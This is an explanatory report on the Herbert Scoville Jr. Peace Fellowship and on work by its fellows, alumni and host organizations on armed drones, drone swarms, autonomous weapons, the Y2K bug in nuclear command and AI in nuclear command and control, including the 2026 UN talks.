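# The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship and Its Work on Autonomous Weapons, AI and Emerging Technology

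## How the fellowship works and how its scope widened beyond nuclear weapons

The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship is a paid program that places recent college and graduate school alumni with peace and security organizations in Washington, DC. Fellows work full time for six to nine months at one of about 25 participating nonprofits. Some hosts are large think tanks, such as the Brookings Institution, while others, such as the Win Without War Education Fund, are closer to advocacy groups. The program is small, with 234 fellowships awarded in thirty-nine years, or about six a year, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Our Mission*. It grew out of nuclear arms control and now also accepts projects on drones, artificial intelligence, cyber warfare, space and biosecurity (measures against the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous biological agents).

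Herbert "Pete" Scoville Jr. (1915–1985) was a physical chemist who spent most of his career in government and his last sixteen years campaigning for arms control. According to the Scoville Fellowship's *Herbert Scoville, Jr*, he was arguing for a US–Soviet nuclear test ban as early as 1954. At the Central Intelligence Agency, from 1955 to 1963, he helped develop technology for independently verifying whether countries comply with arms treaties. He then spent six years at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, where he helped form the American positions on the Limited Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. After leaving government, he helped found the Arms Control Association, a Washington research and advocacy group, and fought the MX missile and the "Star Wars" missile defense program. He also made an effort to help young people who wanted to enter the field, and the fellowship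 began in 1987 to continue that work.

### From application to placement

Applicants need a bachelor's degree by the start date. Foreign nationals can apply only if they already live in the United States, and the program prefers people without much experience of government or public-interest work in Washington. The Scoville Fellowship's *Application Information* requires a CV, transcripts, two reference letters, a list of five or six preferred hosts and two essays of up to 750 words. One essay is personal, and the other must answer the question "What is the greatest emerging threat to international peace and security and why?" and recommend solutions. The question covers every issue area the program accepts, so the threat need not be technological. An essay on tensions in the Arctic would qualify.

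The board of directors picks finalists for interviews over Zoom. For the fall 2026 semester, the Scoville Fellowship's *2026 Finalists* set the interviews for June 12 and told each finalist to hold 20-to-30-minute informational interviews with five or six hosts beforehand. These conversations settle where a finalist would work if selected and what he or she would do there, but they don't affect the board's decision. The program urges finalists to agree on specific projects and tasks rather than a broad subject such as weapons of mass destruction. Successful finalists then choose a host. If two of them want the same one, the host decides between them, according to the Scoville Fellowship's *Participating Organizations*.

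A host that has just had a fellow generally sits out the next two semesters so that fellows are spread evenly among the organizations. For fall 2026, this ruled out the Friends Committee on National Legislation Education Fund, the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Win Without War Education Fund. The program does not seem to apply the rule uniformly. The Union of Concerned Scientists and the Center for Strategic and International Studies were not excluded, although they, like the Friends Committee, had hosted fellows in fall 2025. A fellow's subject depends a good deal on which hosts are available. An applicant may propose a project on military AI, but someone at an available host has to want it and be able to supervise it.

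Fellows earn $4,283 a month, an annual rate of $51,396, according to the program's job notice on Idealist, *Scoville Peace Fellow* (2026). They also receive partial compensation for health insurance, travel costs to Washington and $1,200 for conferences or courses. A board member and a former fellow mentor each fellow. Fellows may research, write and organize events, but they may not lobby Congress, even if their host organization does. Each fellow signs an agreement with a supervisor.

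The program must report every fellow's activities to the foundations that fund it. It tells finalists that documents it can show to funders are helpful, but it does not require anyone to publish. Counting publications can therefore understate the program's work, since a fellow who spent eight months organizing briefings may not have published anything.

Much of the work people associate with the program was not done by fellows on its payroll. *Placement work*, which a fellow did during the fellowship, is direct evidence of how the program uses its money. *Alumni work*, which a former fellow did afterwards, is evidence about the people the program selects, and perhaps about how it shaped them. *Host work* is research or advocacy by a host organization, whether or not a fellow took part, and may not result from the program at all.

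Alex Stolar's career shows why a fellow's placement should be distinguished from later work. As a 2007 fellow, he worked in the South Asia program of the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank that often hosts fellows, and wrote about Pakistan and Indian decision-making in the 2001–2002 standoff. He later led a team in the State Department's Biosecurity Engagement Program, but that does not make his fellowship a biosecurity placement. Alumni work and host work can overlap. The Arms Control Association has hosted 12 fellows, and its executive director, Daryl Kimball, and policy director, Kelsey Davenport, are both former fellows, so a paper by either of them belongs to both categories.

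### When technology entered the program's list

Fellows worked on subjects other than nuclear weapons long before the program mentioned technology. The Stimson Center's list of its own fellows shows Frances Bourne working on landmines in 1997 and Edward Palmisano on United Nations peacekeeping in 2000. In 2002 Jonathan Davis studied the transfer of American and European technology to China, and in 2005 Victoria Johnson contributed research to a plan for converting former Soviet bioweapons facilities to vaccine production. Fellows could evidently work on such subjects without the program giving them their own categories. But the program's official list of subjects does matter, because the program warned in 2016, and warns now, that it is unlikely to select applicants whose interests fall outside it.

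An older, undated description on the Stimson page covers weapons of mass destruction, missile defense, the weapons trade and peacekeeping, but not emerging technology. *Scoville Peace Fellowship in DC for Recent Grads* (2016), a copy of the program's application page from September of that year, lists eleven issue areas, including the defense budget, export controls, peacebuilding and the cleanup of nuclear weapons sites. None concerns drones, computers or AI, although an applicant could have proposed such work under the broad category "International Security". On September 11, 2018, the University of Illinois' *Scoville Scholarship Available* (2018) still gave a list without technology.

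The earliest known use of the phrase "emerging technology threats" is in a Scoville Fellowship flyer for the October 2019 deadline. Ohio State's *The Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship* (2019), a notice on the website that hosts the flyer, is dated September 19 of that year. So the change probably came between the two Septembers, though the Illinois notice is not strong evidence on its own, since universities often reuse old text. The phrase also appears in the fellowship's 2020 and 2025 flyers, the latter of which adds global health security.

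| Program text | Technology | Biology and health | Monthly salary |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Scoville Peace Fellowship in DC for Recent Grads*, September 2016 | None | Biological weapons and terrorism | $3,000 |
| Scoville Fellowship flyer, October 2019 deadline | "Emerging technology threats" | Biological weapons | $3,300 |
| Scoville Fellowship flyer, October 2020 deadline | Same phrase | Biological weapons | $3,400 |
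| Scoville Fellowship flyer, January 2025 deadline | Same phrase | Biological weapons, global health security | $4,079 |
| Scoville Fellowship application page, 2026 semesters | A category with a definition | Biological weapons, plus a category for biosecurity and pandemics | $4,283 |

On its current application page, the program refers to "four broad areas" but lists five: Emerging Technology Threats, Nuclear Nonproliferation and WMD, the Climate and Security nexus, Peacebuilding and Conflict Resolution, and Global Health Security. Emerging Technology Threats includes questions about the "development, deployment, and use of drones, artificial intelligence, cyber warfare, satellites and space" as they relate to security.

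The most likely explanation is that someone added the health category at the end and forgot to change the number. Georgetown University's *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship*, with deadlines for 2024–25, lists only four areas and omits health, while the University of Oregon's page of the same title, with deadlines for 2025–26, lists all five. The 2025 flyer is a safer guide to when the fifth category was added than these two pages, because Georgetown's page also gives the salary as $3,300, the figure from 2019, so its staff may have updated only the deadlines.

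The program does not name autonomous weapons in any of these categories. A lethal autonomous weapon system is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human action once activated. A project on such weapons would fit most easily under Emerging Technology Threats, which includes drones and AI. It could also fit under Peacebuilding and Conflict Resolution, which includes conventional weapons, the arms trade and support for international agreements, since a proposed treaty on autonomous weapons relates to all three.

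Work on nuclear command is just as hard to categorize. Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the sensors, networks, people and procedures that leaders use to receive warnings and to order or withhold nuclear use. Much of the debate about AI in NC3 concerns keeping a human in the loop, which means that a person must approve a decision before a machine carries it out. A fellow's project on that subject fits equally well under nuclear weapons or technology, so any count by category involves some judgment.

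### What the funder's descriptions add

Carnegie Corporation of New York, which by June 2026 had become the Andrew Carnegie Foundation, has funded the program since 2009. It is separate from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, one of the fellowship's hosts. Carnegie Corporation's *Herbert Scoville Jr. Peace Fellowship* lists nine grants, six of them with descriptions. The June 2016 and June 2018 descriptions mention nonproliferation, conflict resolution and terrorism prevention but not technology, which is consistent with the dating from the flyers. The June 2020 description lists "emerging technology trends" alongside nuclear weapons, climate and conflict as threats the field works to reduce. The December 2021 description repeats this, and the December 2023 description uses "emerging technological advances" instead.

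In December 2025 Carnegie made what it called a final grant to the fellowship, for 24 months. Its description of the program again left out technology, calling the fellowship an entry point into "nuclear and international security policy". The grant was $320,000, part of an $8.2 million package for reducing nuclear dangers (Carnegie Corporation, 2026). Carnegie was still funding work on technology, but through other organizations. The same package included $400,000 for the Institute for Security and Technology to run an accelerator on AI and nuclear policy, and a few months earlier Carnegie had announced $3.2 million for seven projects on nuclear risk and new technologies, including AI and outer space (Carnegie Corporation, 2025). The Scoville grant, at least on paper, was for training people for nuclear and security careers.

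Funding may have drawn the program toward technology. Carnegie Corporation's *Six Nuclear Security Programs Win Major Grants* (2015) announced $3 million for research on how advances in areas such as cyberspace and hypersonic flight might increase nuclear risks, four years before the phrase appeared on the program's flyer in autumn 2019. But the phrase did not appear in Carnegie's grant description until June 2020, and foundations often take such wording from the applicant's proposal. Pressure from hosts, interest among applicants and imitation of a fashionable phrase are also possible reasons for the change. The reason is not given in any public document, including the program's pages and Carnegie's grant descriptions.

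### What fellows have worked on

The program had awarded 190 fellowships when it issued its 2019 flyer, so it has awarded about 44 since. The Scoville Fellowship's *Meet our Fellows* briefly profiles twelve of these later fellows, from Fall 2024 to Spring 2026.

Seven of the twelve profiles are mainly nuclear. Simon Thorpe works on the security of nuclear materials, and Elena Tiedens, who is interested in where nuclear and environmental threats meet, joined a project on nuclear issues. Celia McDowall studies the psychology of nuclear signaling, Sam Rafizad studies Iran's nuclear program, and Lipi Shetty studies disarmament and nuclear justice. Allie Maloney was at the Nuclear Information Project of the Federation of American Scientists. Marlena Broeker, a Fall 2024 fellow at the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, is the only one of the twelve whose profile mentions emerging technologies.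 It lists her subjects as NATO's nuclear relations, emerging technologies and the evolution of deterrence theory. In *Continuing to Build the Next Generation of Peace and Security Experts*, Broeker (2025) summed up her fellowship as work on nuclear weapons issues.

The other five fellows' subjects varied. Sana Motorwala researched conflicts in the Middle East, Lydia El-Sayegh worked in a program on militarism and human rights, and Allie Hansen is interested in arms manufacturing and trade. Lucas Ruiz worked on American grand strategy and diplomacy. Sean Manning gave defense spending and arms control as his interests, and he could be counted as an eighth nuclear fellow because the program files defense spending under its nuclear category. No fellow's main subject was AI, drones, cyber warfare, space or global health.

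Twelve people is a small sample, and a one-paragraph profile can leave out a lot. Some earlier fellows did deal with emerging technology. The Federation of American Scientists took Ishan Sharma in Fall 2020 specifically to work on emerging technologies and biosecurity. Sylvia Mishra was a fellow at the Nuclear Threat Initiative in Spring 2018, before the phrase "emerging technologies" appeared on any known flyer. In a testimonial on the Scoville Fellowship home page, she credits the program with helping her understand how new technologies affect nuclear deterrence.

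The Scoville Fellowship's list *Articles by Scoville Fellows in Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has 87 entries under 26 names. Four articles appear twice because two former fellows wrote them together and each has an entry, so the list covers 83 different articles. Only three are plainly about drones, computer failure or bioterrorism: Rachel Stohl's 2016 article on the American lethal drone program, Michael Kraig's 1999 article on nuclear weapons and the Y2K computer bug, and a 2022 article on bioterrorism that Philipp Bleek wrote with two colleagues. Of these, only Kraig's could have been placement work, since it came out within nine months of a Fall 1998 start. Stohl had finished her fellowship about eighteen years before her article came out, and Bleek more than twenty years before his.

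Most of the remaining 80 concern nuclear weapons, materials or diplomacy. Judging by titles, the clearest exceptions are two articles on how governments handle climate information, one on Syria's chemical weapons and one on President Biden's budget. The subject of a 2005 piece called "Double-Edged Shield" is unclear from its title. Masako Toki's 2009 article on a North Korean satellite launch could count as a technology article on a very literal reading, since satellites now belong to that category.

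The 4 percent figure is not a reliable measure of technology's share of fellows' work as a whole. Scientists from the Manhattan Project founded the *Bulletin* in 1945 and nuclear weapons remain its core subject, so former fellows who write about them are more likely to publish there, while those who moved into cybersecurity or surveillance would often publish elsewhere. A few authors also dominate the list. Kingston Reif, Mackenzie Knight-Boyle and Masako Toki account for 47 of the 83 articles, and Knight-Boyle wrote 13 of her 15 with the same three co-authors, on the world's nuclear arsenals.

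Lists of fellows' articles in other outlets partly test whether the *Bulletin*'s nuclear focus explains why its list includes so little on technology. The Scoville Fellowship's *Articles by Scoville Fellows in War on the Rocks*, which covers a defense and strategy website, has 31 entries, or 30 without a repeated article. On a generous count, four deal with technology: drone swarms (several drones that share information and coordinate their actions), cyber coercion after the Sony hack, situational awareness and nuclear risk, and misperceptions about weapons in space. That is a larger share than in the *Bulletin*, as one would expect if the choice of magazine mattered. But the Scoville Fellowship's *Article by Scoville Fellows in Inkstick* has 41 entries, or 39 without repeats, and none is recognizably about technology. *Inkstick* is a foreign policy magazine with no special attachment to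 nuclear weapons, and fellows have written there about refugees, Sudan, policing in Colombia and the World Cup in Qatar. The *Bulletin*'s focus therefore explains why its list is so heavily nuclear, but it does not fully explain why technology is so scarce. The program's yearly lists, such as the Scoville Fellowship's *2018 Publications*, would provide a fairer sample because they cover all outlets and include books and media appearances.

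The *Bulletin* list also goes back to 1999, two decades before the program had a technology category, and it seems unfair to use the early articles as evidence against a policy that did not yet exist. The list includes 21 articles by six people whose fellowships began in Fall 2019 or later, and none is about AI, drones, cyber warfare or biosecurity. The closest is an April 2025 article by Celia McDowall and Ankit Panda on "Golden Dome", President Trump's missile defense plan, a successor to the program that Scoville opposed in the 1980s.

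## Drones, drone swarms and autonomous weapons

The best-documented work on drones and autonomous weapons connected with the program came from former fellows and a host organization, and none of it was done as part of a fellowship placement. It covers systems ranging from remotely piloted aircraft to weapons that could choose their own targets.

### Armed drones and official secrecy

Rachel Stohl held her fellowship in Fall 1997 at the British American Security Information Council, a nonprofit research group. By 2014 she was directing the Stimson Center's Task Force on U.S. Drone Policy. John Abizaid, a retired general, and Rosa Brooks, a former Pentagon adviser, co-chaired the task force, which asked the government to disclose far more about its drone strikes. Stimson hosts Scoville fellows, so Stohl's work on drones there is the work of both a former fellow and a host organization.

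Stohl (2016), in *It's Time for Transparency in the US Lethal Drone Program*, attributed the program's problems to intelligence rather than to the aircraft, which had little autonomy in the use of force. Crews flew them remotely, and people chose the targets. A missile like the Hellfire can hit a particular person, so a great deal depends on whether the government has picked the right one. That depends on how much data analysts have, how well they study it and how much evidence officials require before a strike.

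By mid-2016 the United States had carried out more than 500 strikes in countries where it was not engaged in active combat, such as Pakistan, Somalia and Yemen. Some unofficial estimates put civilian deaths at 500 to 1,000. The government had published almost nothing that would let outsiders check these figures or judge whether the strikes worked. Stohl feared that other countries acquiring armed drones would carry out similar strikes with the same secrecy.

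Her claim that drones are "simply platforms" seems too strong. She quotes President Obama's remark that drones had become easy to use without thinking through the ramifications, and she mentions the criticism that they lower the threshold for entering a conflict. Both points concern the aircraft, because a government that risks no pilot has less reason to hesitate. Transparency would help the public judge the strikes, but it wouldn't remove the temptation to launch them.

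Stohl asked for casualty figures broken down by the date and place of each strike, and the armed group each dead person allegedly belonged to. She also wanted the government's criteria for classifying people as combatants or civilians, its procedures for investigating strikes, its legal justifications and its rules for compensation when civilians die.

The administration released its first official casualty figures on July 1, 2016, fifteen days after the article came out. The article probably had little influence on the release, since officials had already promised the figures in March. Stimson's earlier work may have added to the pressure. In February the center had given the administration a D for its progress on the task force's recommendations, and outlets including Connecticut Public (2016) reported its finding of "virtually no progress".

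The government estimated that its strikes outside war zones had killed between 64 and 116 civilians, according to the Stimson Center. Even the higher number is less than a quarter of the lowest unofficial estimate Stohl had cited. The estimates may not cover the same years or countries, but without figures for individual strikes, outsiders could not tell why they differed so much. Stohl called the release of the government's estimate an important step but said she still lacked the information to judge whether the tactic was working, according to the Stimson Center's *Rachel Stohl quoted in The New York Times on Drone Data Transparency*.

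Obama also signed an executive order requiring annual reports on civilian casualties, as The Intercept's *Obama Administration Finally Releases Its Dubious Drone Death Toll* (2016) noted. The order partly met Stohl's other requests by directing agencies to investigate incidents, acknowledge responsibility for civilian deaths and compensate families. In October, Human Rights First (2016) and 11 other groups urged Obama to implement the order before he left office. By the end of the year the administration had also released a redacted version of its policy guidance on strikes and a report on the legal basis for using force.

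Common Dreams' *U.S. Has Only Acknowledged A Fifth of Lethal Drone Strikes* (2017) covered a study by Columbia Law School's Human Rights Clinic and the Sana'a Center for Strategic Studies, which found that the United States had acknowledged only about 20 percent of its reported strikes. The Sana'a Center credited the government with particularly important advances in 2016, but in March 2019 President Trump's Executive Order 13862 revoked the requirement for annual reports.

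### Drones that coordinate with one another

Philipp Bleek was a Fall 1999 fellow at the Arms Control Association and the Federation of American Scientists. In 2012 and 2013 he advised the Pentagon official in charge of nuclear, chemical and biological defense programs, according to the Middlebury Institute's *Associate Professor Philipp Bleek Presented at the Naval Postgraduate School*. He was teaching at Middlebury when he and Zachary Kallenborn, an independent analyst, published *Drones of Mass Destruction* in War on the Rocks in February 2019. The article draws on their longer paper in the *Nonproliferation Review*.

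Kallenborn and Bleek define a swarm by the communication between its drones rather than their number. The drones pursue a shared objective while "autonomously altering their behavior based on communication with one another". If fifty crews fly fifty drones separately and one drone's camera picks up an obstacle, someone has to warn the other crews. In a swarm, that drone passes on the information and the others change course by themselves. Relying on communication is also a weakness, because an enemy who jams the signals or feeds in false information can disrupt the whole group.

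The definition does not specify whether a person or the swarm decides to attack. A swarm that coordinates its own movements but waits for a person to approve each strike would not be a lethal autonomous weapon system.

Kallenborn and Bleek think swarms could help countries both carry out nuclear attacks and defend against them. Defenders might use swarms against incoming missiles and bombers, or to search for enemy submarines, though the country that owns the submarines would hardly consider that defensive. Attackers might use them to confuse air defenses or gather information about targets. Kallenborn and Bleek expect the defensive uses to matter more, because nuclear weapons are already so destructive that better delivery would change little, whereas a country that came to doubt its own missiles could get through might build more of them or act more aggressively in a crisis. Much of this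 is speculative, and they leave open whether lightweight drones could stop a warhead.

Kallenborn and Bleek expect drone swarms to help attackers who use chemical and biological weapons more than they help defenders. These weapons are unreliable and tend to kill indiscriminately, which helps explain why most armed forces give them only a marginal role. Swarms could reduce both drawbacks, and the two researchers worry that this would weaken the norms against such weapons. Swarms could also help defenders detect an attack, map the contaminated area and clean it up. Kallenborn and Bleek consider these benefits smaller because attacks are rare and it is uncertain whether anyone can build reliable detectors for drones to carry.

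They want the US Commerce Department to restrict exports of drones capable of swarming, and the State Department to check whether existing agreements are adequate, such as the Missile Technology Control Regime, under which supplier countries limit exports of missiles and individual drones. They ask the Department of Homeland Security to fund research on detection and decontamination, and the intelligence agencies to watch foreign programs, particularly China's. The Defense Department would study how adversaries might use swarms and expand its own research into uses related to nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. This last proposal is in tension with the export controls, since other governments may be reluctant to limit a technology that the United States is itself developing.

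Despite its title, the article doesn't classify swarms themselves as weapons of mass destruction. Kallenborn addressed that question in his own study, where he thanked Bleek for feedback. He wrote that if swarms belong in this category, various treaties apply to them and their use may justify military intervention. The Modern War Institute at West Point has also published an argument for classifying armed, fully autonomous swarms as weapons of mass destruction.

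The main objection is that the category is too vague to carry such consequences. The Modern War Institute article itself cites a review by Seth Carus that found twenty definitions in use within the US government alone. Critics also complain that the term equates chemical and biological weapons with far more dangerous nuclear ones. Another War on the Rocks article, which defends the term, recounts their argument that it made people more afraid of Iraq's supposed arsenal. The objection to the label seems right. Governments can restrict exports of swarms, or require a person to approve their attacks, without calling them weapons of mass destruction. Some swarms might kill thousands of people and others only a few, so including them all would make the term even less informative.

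### The Arms Control Association on autonomy and escalation

*Assessing the Dangers* (Klare, 2023) treated drones and swarms as part of a wider problem. Michael Klare, a retired professor of peace studies, wrote the report for the Arms Control Association, one of the fellowship's host organizations. Daryl Kimball, the association's executive director and a former Scoville fellow (Fall 1989, Physicians for Social Responsibility), conceived the series of magazine articles on which Klare based the report and suggested changes to the text.

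The report covers autonomous weapons, hypersonic missiles (which are maneuverable and fly at more than five times the speed of sound), cyberweapons and automated battlefield decision-making. Klare worries that all of them could weaken strategic stability, the condition in which no nuclear power sees an advantage in using its weapons first during a crisis. A country under attack by fast missiles or hackers may be unable to tell whether the enemy wants to win a conventional battle or destroy its nuclear forces. If it fears for its nuclear forces, it may use them before it loses them. The danger is greater where the same warning and communications systems serve both conventional and nuclear forces.

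Klare describes autonomy as a matter of degree. The Phalanx gun on US warships can fire by itself at incoming missiles, but it can't search for targets. Israel's Harpy drone can loiter over an area for hours, find enemy radars and destroy them. The US Navy predicted that uncrewed vessels would make up as much as a third of its combat fleet by 2035, and a Pentagon research agency was developing a warship with no space for a crew. Klare expects competition to push countries further toward autonomy, because if one side's machines react faster than people can, its rivals will be tempted to take people out of the decision too.

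He is less careful about which weapons count as autonomous. The Pentagon definition he uses covers only weapons that choose their own targets, but his table of major US autonomous weapons includes the Reaper, which the same table lists as a remotely piloted aircraft. His long lists of American, Chinese and Russian systems are good evidence that armed forces are buying uncrewed machines quickly, but much weaker evidence of how many of these machines can choose their own targets.

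Klare sees at least two ways autonomous weapons might lead to nuclear war. An armed ship or aircraft might lose contact with its controllers and fire on an important target, such as a command center, because its software determined that the circumstances required it. The enemy's response could start an unintended escalation. Alternatively, drone swarms might track down missile-carrying submarines and mobile land-based missiles, which countries rely on because they are hard to find. A first strike would then look more feasible, and nuclear powers might put their weapons on higher alert, raising the risk of a launch by mistake. The association had already made a version of this argument in *Addressing the Risks of Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2018), a statement that listed Kimball and Klare as contacts.

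The submarine argument is weakest where it moves from tracking some submarines to making a first strike look feasible. An attacker would need to find nearly all of them at about the same time, because a single surviving submarine could still destroy many cities. In 2019, Kallenborn and Bleek described a swarm hunting submarines across the ocean as an imaginary scenario that was quickly becoming real. According to Defence and Security, a less authoritative source, a network of drones probably could not expose an entire nuclear fleet. Kallenborn and Bleek also point out that swarms could make nuclear forces more or less survivable, depending on who uses them and how.

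Klare's partial answer is that a government might raise its alert level because it fears an enemy is close to finding its submarines, even if the enemy isn't. This is plausible, and Kallenborn and Bleek expect similar behavior from a state that doubts its own forces. But Klare concludes that accidental or inadvertent nuclear war would become "far more likely", and his chapter offers no estimate or past case to support such a large increase. A worried government could also respond in safer ways, such as sending more submarines to sea or making them quieter.

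Klare describes several possible ways to restrain autonomous weapons. Countries could add a ban to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that already restricts mines and blinding lasers. But its members decide by consensus, and Russia and the United States had blocked consideration of a binding ban. Supporters could instead seek a treaty like the 2017 Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons through the UN General Assembly, where a majority is enough. France and Germany had suggested a political declaration with a nonbinding code of conduct. The United States preferred that each country set rules for its own forces, such as rigorous testing before deployment.

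For emerging technologies as a whole, he recommends starting with public education and unofficial meetings between experts from the major powers. Governments could then limit their own weapons voluntarily, hold talks on strategic stability and eventually reach formal agreements.

A ban on fully autonomous weapons would address only some of the dangers he describes. If a person had to approve every attack, a ship that lost contact with its controllers would have to hold its fire. That rule would do little to protect submarines, because a swarm could still track them and report their positions to a human commander. Talks on strategic stability seem more useful for that problem, since the major powers could discuss limits on tracking one another's submarines.

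Recent fellows at the association do not appear to have worked on this subject. Lipi Shetty, a Spring 2025 fellow, focused on nuclear disarmament, and her profiles on the Scoville Fellowship and Arms Control Association websites do not mention autonomous weapons. The Scoville Fellowship's *Articles by Scoville Fellows in Just Security* has twelve entries for Sang-Min Kim, a Spring 2021 fellow at the association, and none is about autonomous weapons. The association still works on emerging technology, and its *Emerging Technology* page includes several 2026 pieces on AI and nuclear war.

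### The UN decision of November 2026

Efforts to address autonomous weapons through the UN General Assembly had made some progress by the end of 2024. Klare (2024) reported in *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions* that the Assembly had voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, to hold two days of informal consultations in New York the following year. The Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition that wants a binding treaty, called the resolution a "small step". UN Secretary-General António Guterres also wanted a treaty and set 2026 as the deadline for starting negotiations. A 2025 United Nations draft resolution noted that he favored prohibiting some autonomous weapons and regulating others.

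The main talks remained in Geneva, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that the convention's members begin negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control. On November 21, 2026, the members agreed only to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement", while Stop Killer Robots complained of a "watered-down mandate".

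The decision extended the discussions by two years without committing anyone to binding rules, and whether any accord would be legally binding remains undecided. Activists accused Russia and the United States of blocking stronger language, and ABC News reported that both want more freedom to develop such weapons. Because the convention works by consensus, either country could still block any text the talks produce.

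## Computers and AI in nuclear command, from the Y2K bug to 2026

Michael Kraig, a Fall 1998 fellow at the British American Security Information Council (BASIC), studied software faults in nuclear command about 21 years before the phrase "emerging technology threats" appeared on the fellowship's flyers. His report, *The Bug in the Bomb*, dealt with the Year 2000 (Y2K) problem. He presented it in Washington in November 1998, according to RFE/RL's *U.S. Expert Says Computer Bug A Problem For Nukes* (1998).

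### The Year 2000 bug

Many older computers stored only the last two digits of the year because memory had once been expensive. Programs that used dates to calculate, compare or sort could go wrong after 1999, as Pike explained in *Year 2000 Problem and Nuclear Weapons* (1998). Suppose a warning computer receives two radar readings ten seconds apart, one just before midnight on New Year's Eve 1999 and one just after. If it takes "00" to mean 1900, it will date the second reading almost a hundred years before the first, and any speed or flight path it calculates from them will be nonsense. It might also discard the second reading as out of date, or crash.

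According to The Nation's *The Nightmare Scenario* (1999), Deputy Defense Secretary John Hamre feared blank screens less than a system that seemed to work while its data was unreliable, because blank screens would at least alert people to a problem.

Kraig argued that repairing computers one by one would not remove this danger, since a repaired computer could still take in bad data from an unrepaired one. The executive summary of his report, in The Co-Intelligence Institute's *Y2K and Nuclear Issues*, adds that the Pentagon relied on millions of embedded chips that engineers had to find and inspect individually. Much of the summary's other evidence concerns poor management. For example, many qualified civilian managers had left in February 1998, and the Pentagon had not released an unclassified September report on repairs to nuclear command systems. These were good reasons to doubt official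 assurances, but they were not evidence that any warning computer would report an attack that wasn't happening. According to Route Fifty's *Nuclear systems could crash in 2000, study says* (1998), senior officials maintained that nuclear systems had the highest priority for repair.

Kraig worried about launch on warning, the American and Russian policy of retaliating after detecting enemy missiles but before they land. Leaders following that policy have only minutes to decide, and little to go on except sensors and computers. He did not expect missiles to launch on their own. "Warheads won't explode in their silos due to computer error," he said in The Sun's *2000 Bug May Induce Risky Nuclear Limbo* (1999). The Washington Times (1999) reported that Bruce Blair, a Brookings analyst, also feared launch on warning in Russia, whose warning network was deteriorating.

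Kraig wanted all the nuclear powers to take their weapons off alert or separate the warheads from the missiles, and to let others verify this. Nobody would then have much reason to fear a surprise attack at the rollover, and a false alarm would matter far less. The proposal had an advantage over repairs because it would work however the computers failed, but it was a lot to ask of governments in little more than a year.

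Washington and Moscow settled for monitoring missile launches together. Russia's defense minister had at first turned down an American offer to share warning data, but by New Year's Eve officers from both countries were working at a joint center. Before midnight, they detected three Scud missiles that Russia had fired at Chechnya, according to the Los Angeles Times (2000). Hamre called the joint watch "an act of reassurance between us and Russia" at a Pentagon briefing, according to a transcript posted by the Federation of American Scientists (2000).

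The one significant failure was at the National Reconnaissance Office, which runs the military's spy satellites. At midnight Greenwich time, a ground computer there broke down and cut the link to a satellite for two to three hours, as Myers reported in *In One of Few Problems, Link to Spy Satellite Fails* (2000). The satellite kept working. A Pentagon spokesman said the failure had not affected the sensors that watch for missile launches, according to a news report in the archive of the Federation of American Scientists (2000).

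The quiet night does not show whether Kraig had exaggerated, because the Pentagon had spent the intervening year on the repairs he feared it would not finish. It also did not test Hamre's worst case, in which people trust data that is wrong, because the people at the ground station could tell that they had lost their data.

Kraig's fellowship is the clearest example from the program's early decades of placement work on technology. Besides the report, Scoville Fellowship's *Michael Kraig* lists the *Bulletin* article he adapted from it, pieces in the *Baltimore Sun* and *Toronto Star*, and a Capitol Hill symposium whose content he coordinated. He also wrote a final BASIC report on Y2K, which the program lists separately from his fellowship activities.

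### AI workshops at the Federation of American Scientists

On February 27, 2025, the Federation of American Scientists held an all-day unclassified workshop in Washington on AI and nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced technology, funded it. Thirty people from the executive branch, Congress, universities, think tanks and foundations attended. Panels covered definitions, the riskiest uses of AI and how people respond to machines. Two academic experts informed a separate discussion of China. The Federation published its findings that June in *Artificial Intelligence, and Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications* (2025).

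Allie Maloney, a Fall 2024 fellow at the Federation, contributed to this work, though it is unclear how much. The Federation thanked her and a colleague, Elliott Gunnell, for their "contribution to the event and this report" but did not name her as an author. Jon Wolfsthal and Oliver Stephenson of the Federation wrote one of the background papers, and Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wrote the other. Her contribution counts as placement work, but the project was her host's. The *Bulletin* article she published under her own name that April was about climate change and nuclear submarines.

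Participants broadly agreed that AI already had a place in NC3, mainly in early warning and signal processing. According to the Federation, the software in use was "classic" AI, which follows rules that people have programmed, and it was unclear whether the government was considering generative AI such as ChatGPT. Participants saw little risk in using AI for maintenance and logistics. They worried most about war planning, targeting and advice to leaders, where real data is scarce and people may have no time to check the output. They knew of no official process for judging proposals to add AI. Much of the American system was too old to run AI, which gave the government time to set rules first.

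The Federation also put early warning among the "low-stakes" uses. That seems wrong, because under launch on warning, an error there could have consequences as bad as an error anywhere else in the system. Participants may have meant that combining sensor data with well-understood software is technically safe.

The Federation recommended guidelines and metrics for every proposed use of AI, technical requirements for human control, talks with other nuclear powers, and training to keep operators' skills from declining. It wanted launch authority to remain off limits to AI. Its most useful proposal may be to check whether a simpler upgrade or a change of doctrine could bring the same benefit at less risk. For example, taking missiles off alert, as Kraig proposed, would give the president more time to decide without new software. Supporters of AI in NC3 often argue that it would also provide more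 time, but some participants feared that it would shorten the time, because faster analysis encourages faster decisions.

A second event on nuclear weapons, on February 10, 2026, drew more than 60 people. The resulting report, the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), sorts the possible uses of AI into eight groups, from weapons research to the transmission of launch orders. It is more cautious about early warning, where using AI to combine sensor data might make an error more likely. One panelist argued that slowness can be useful in a crisis because it leaves time for diplomacy.

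The 2026 policy options are more specific about testing. The Federation wanted the government to test operators and software together under realistic conditions, because a model that does well by itself may still mislead the people using it. It also proposed "firebreaks", barriers to keep a tool approved for maintenance from gradually being used in decisions without a new review. The acknowledgments don't name Maloney or identify anyone as a Scoville fellow, so the report is best regarded as the host organization's work.

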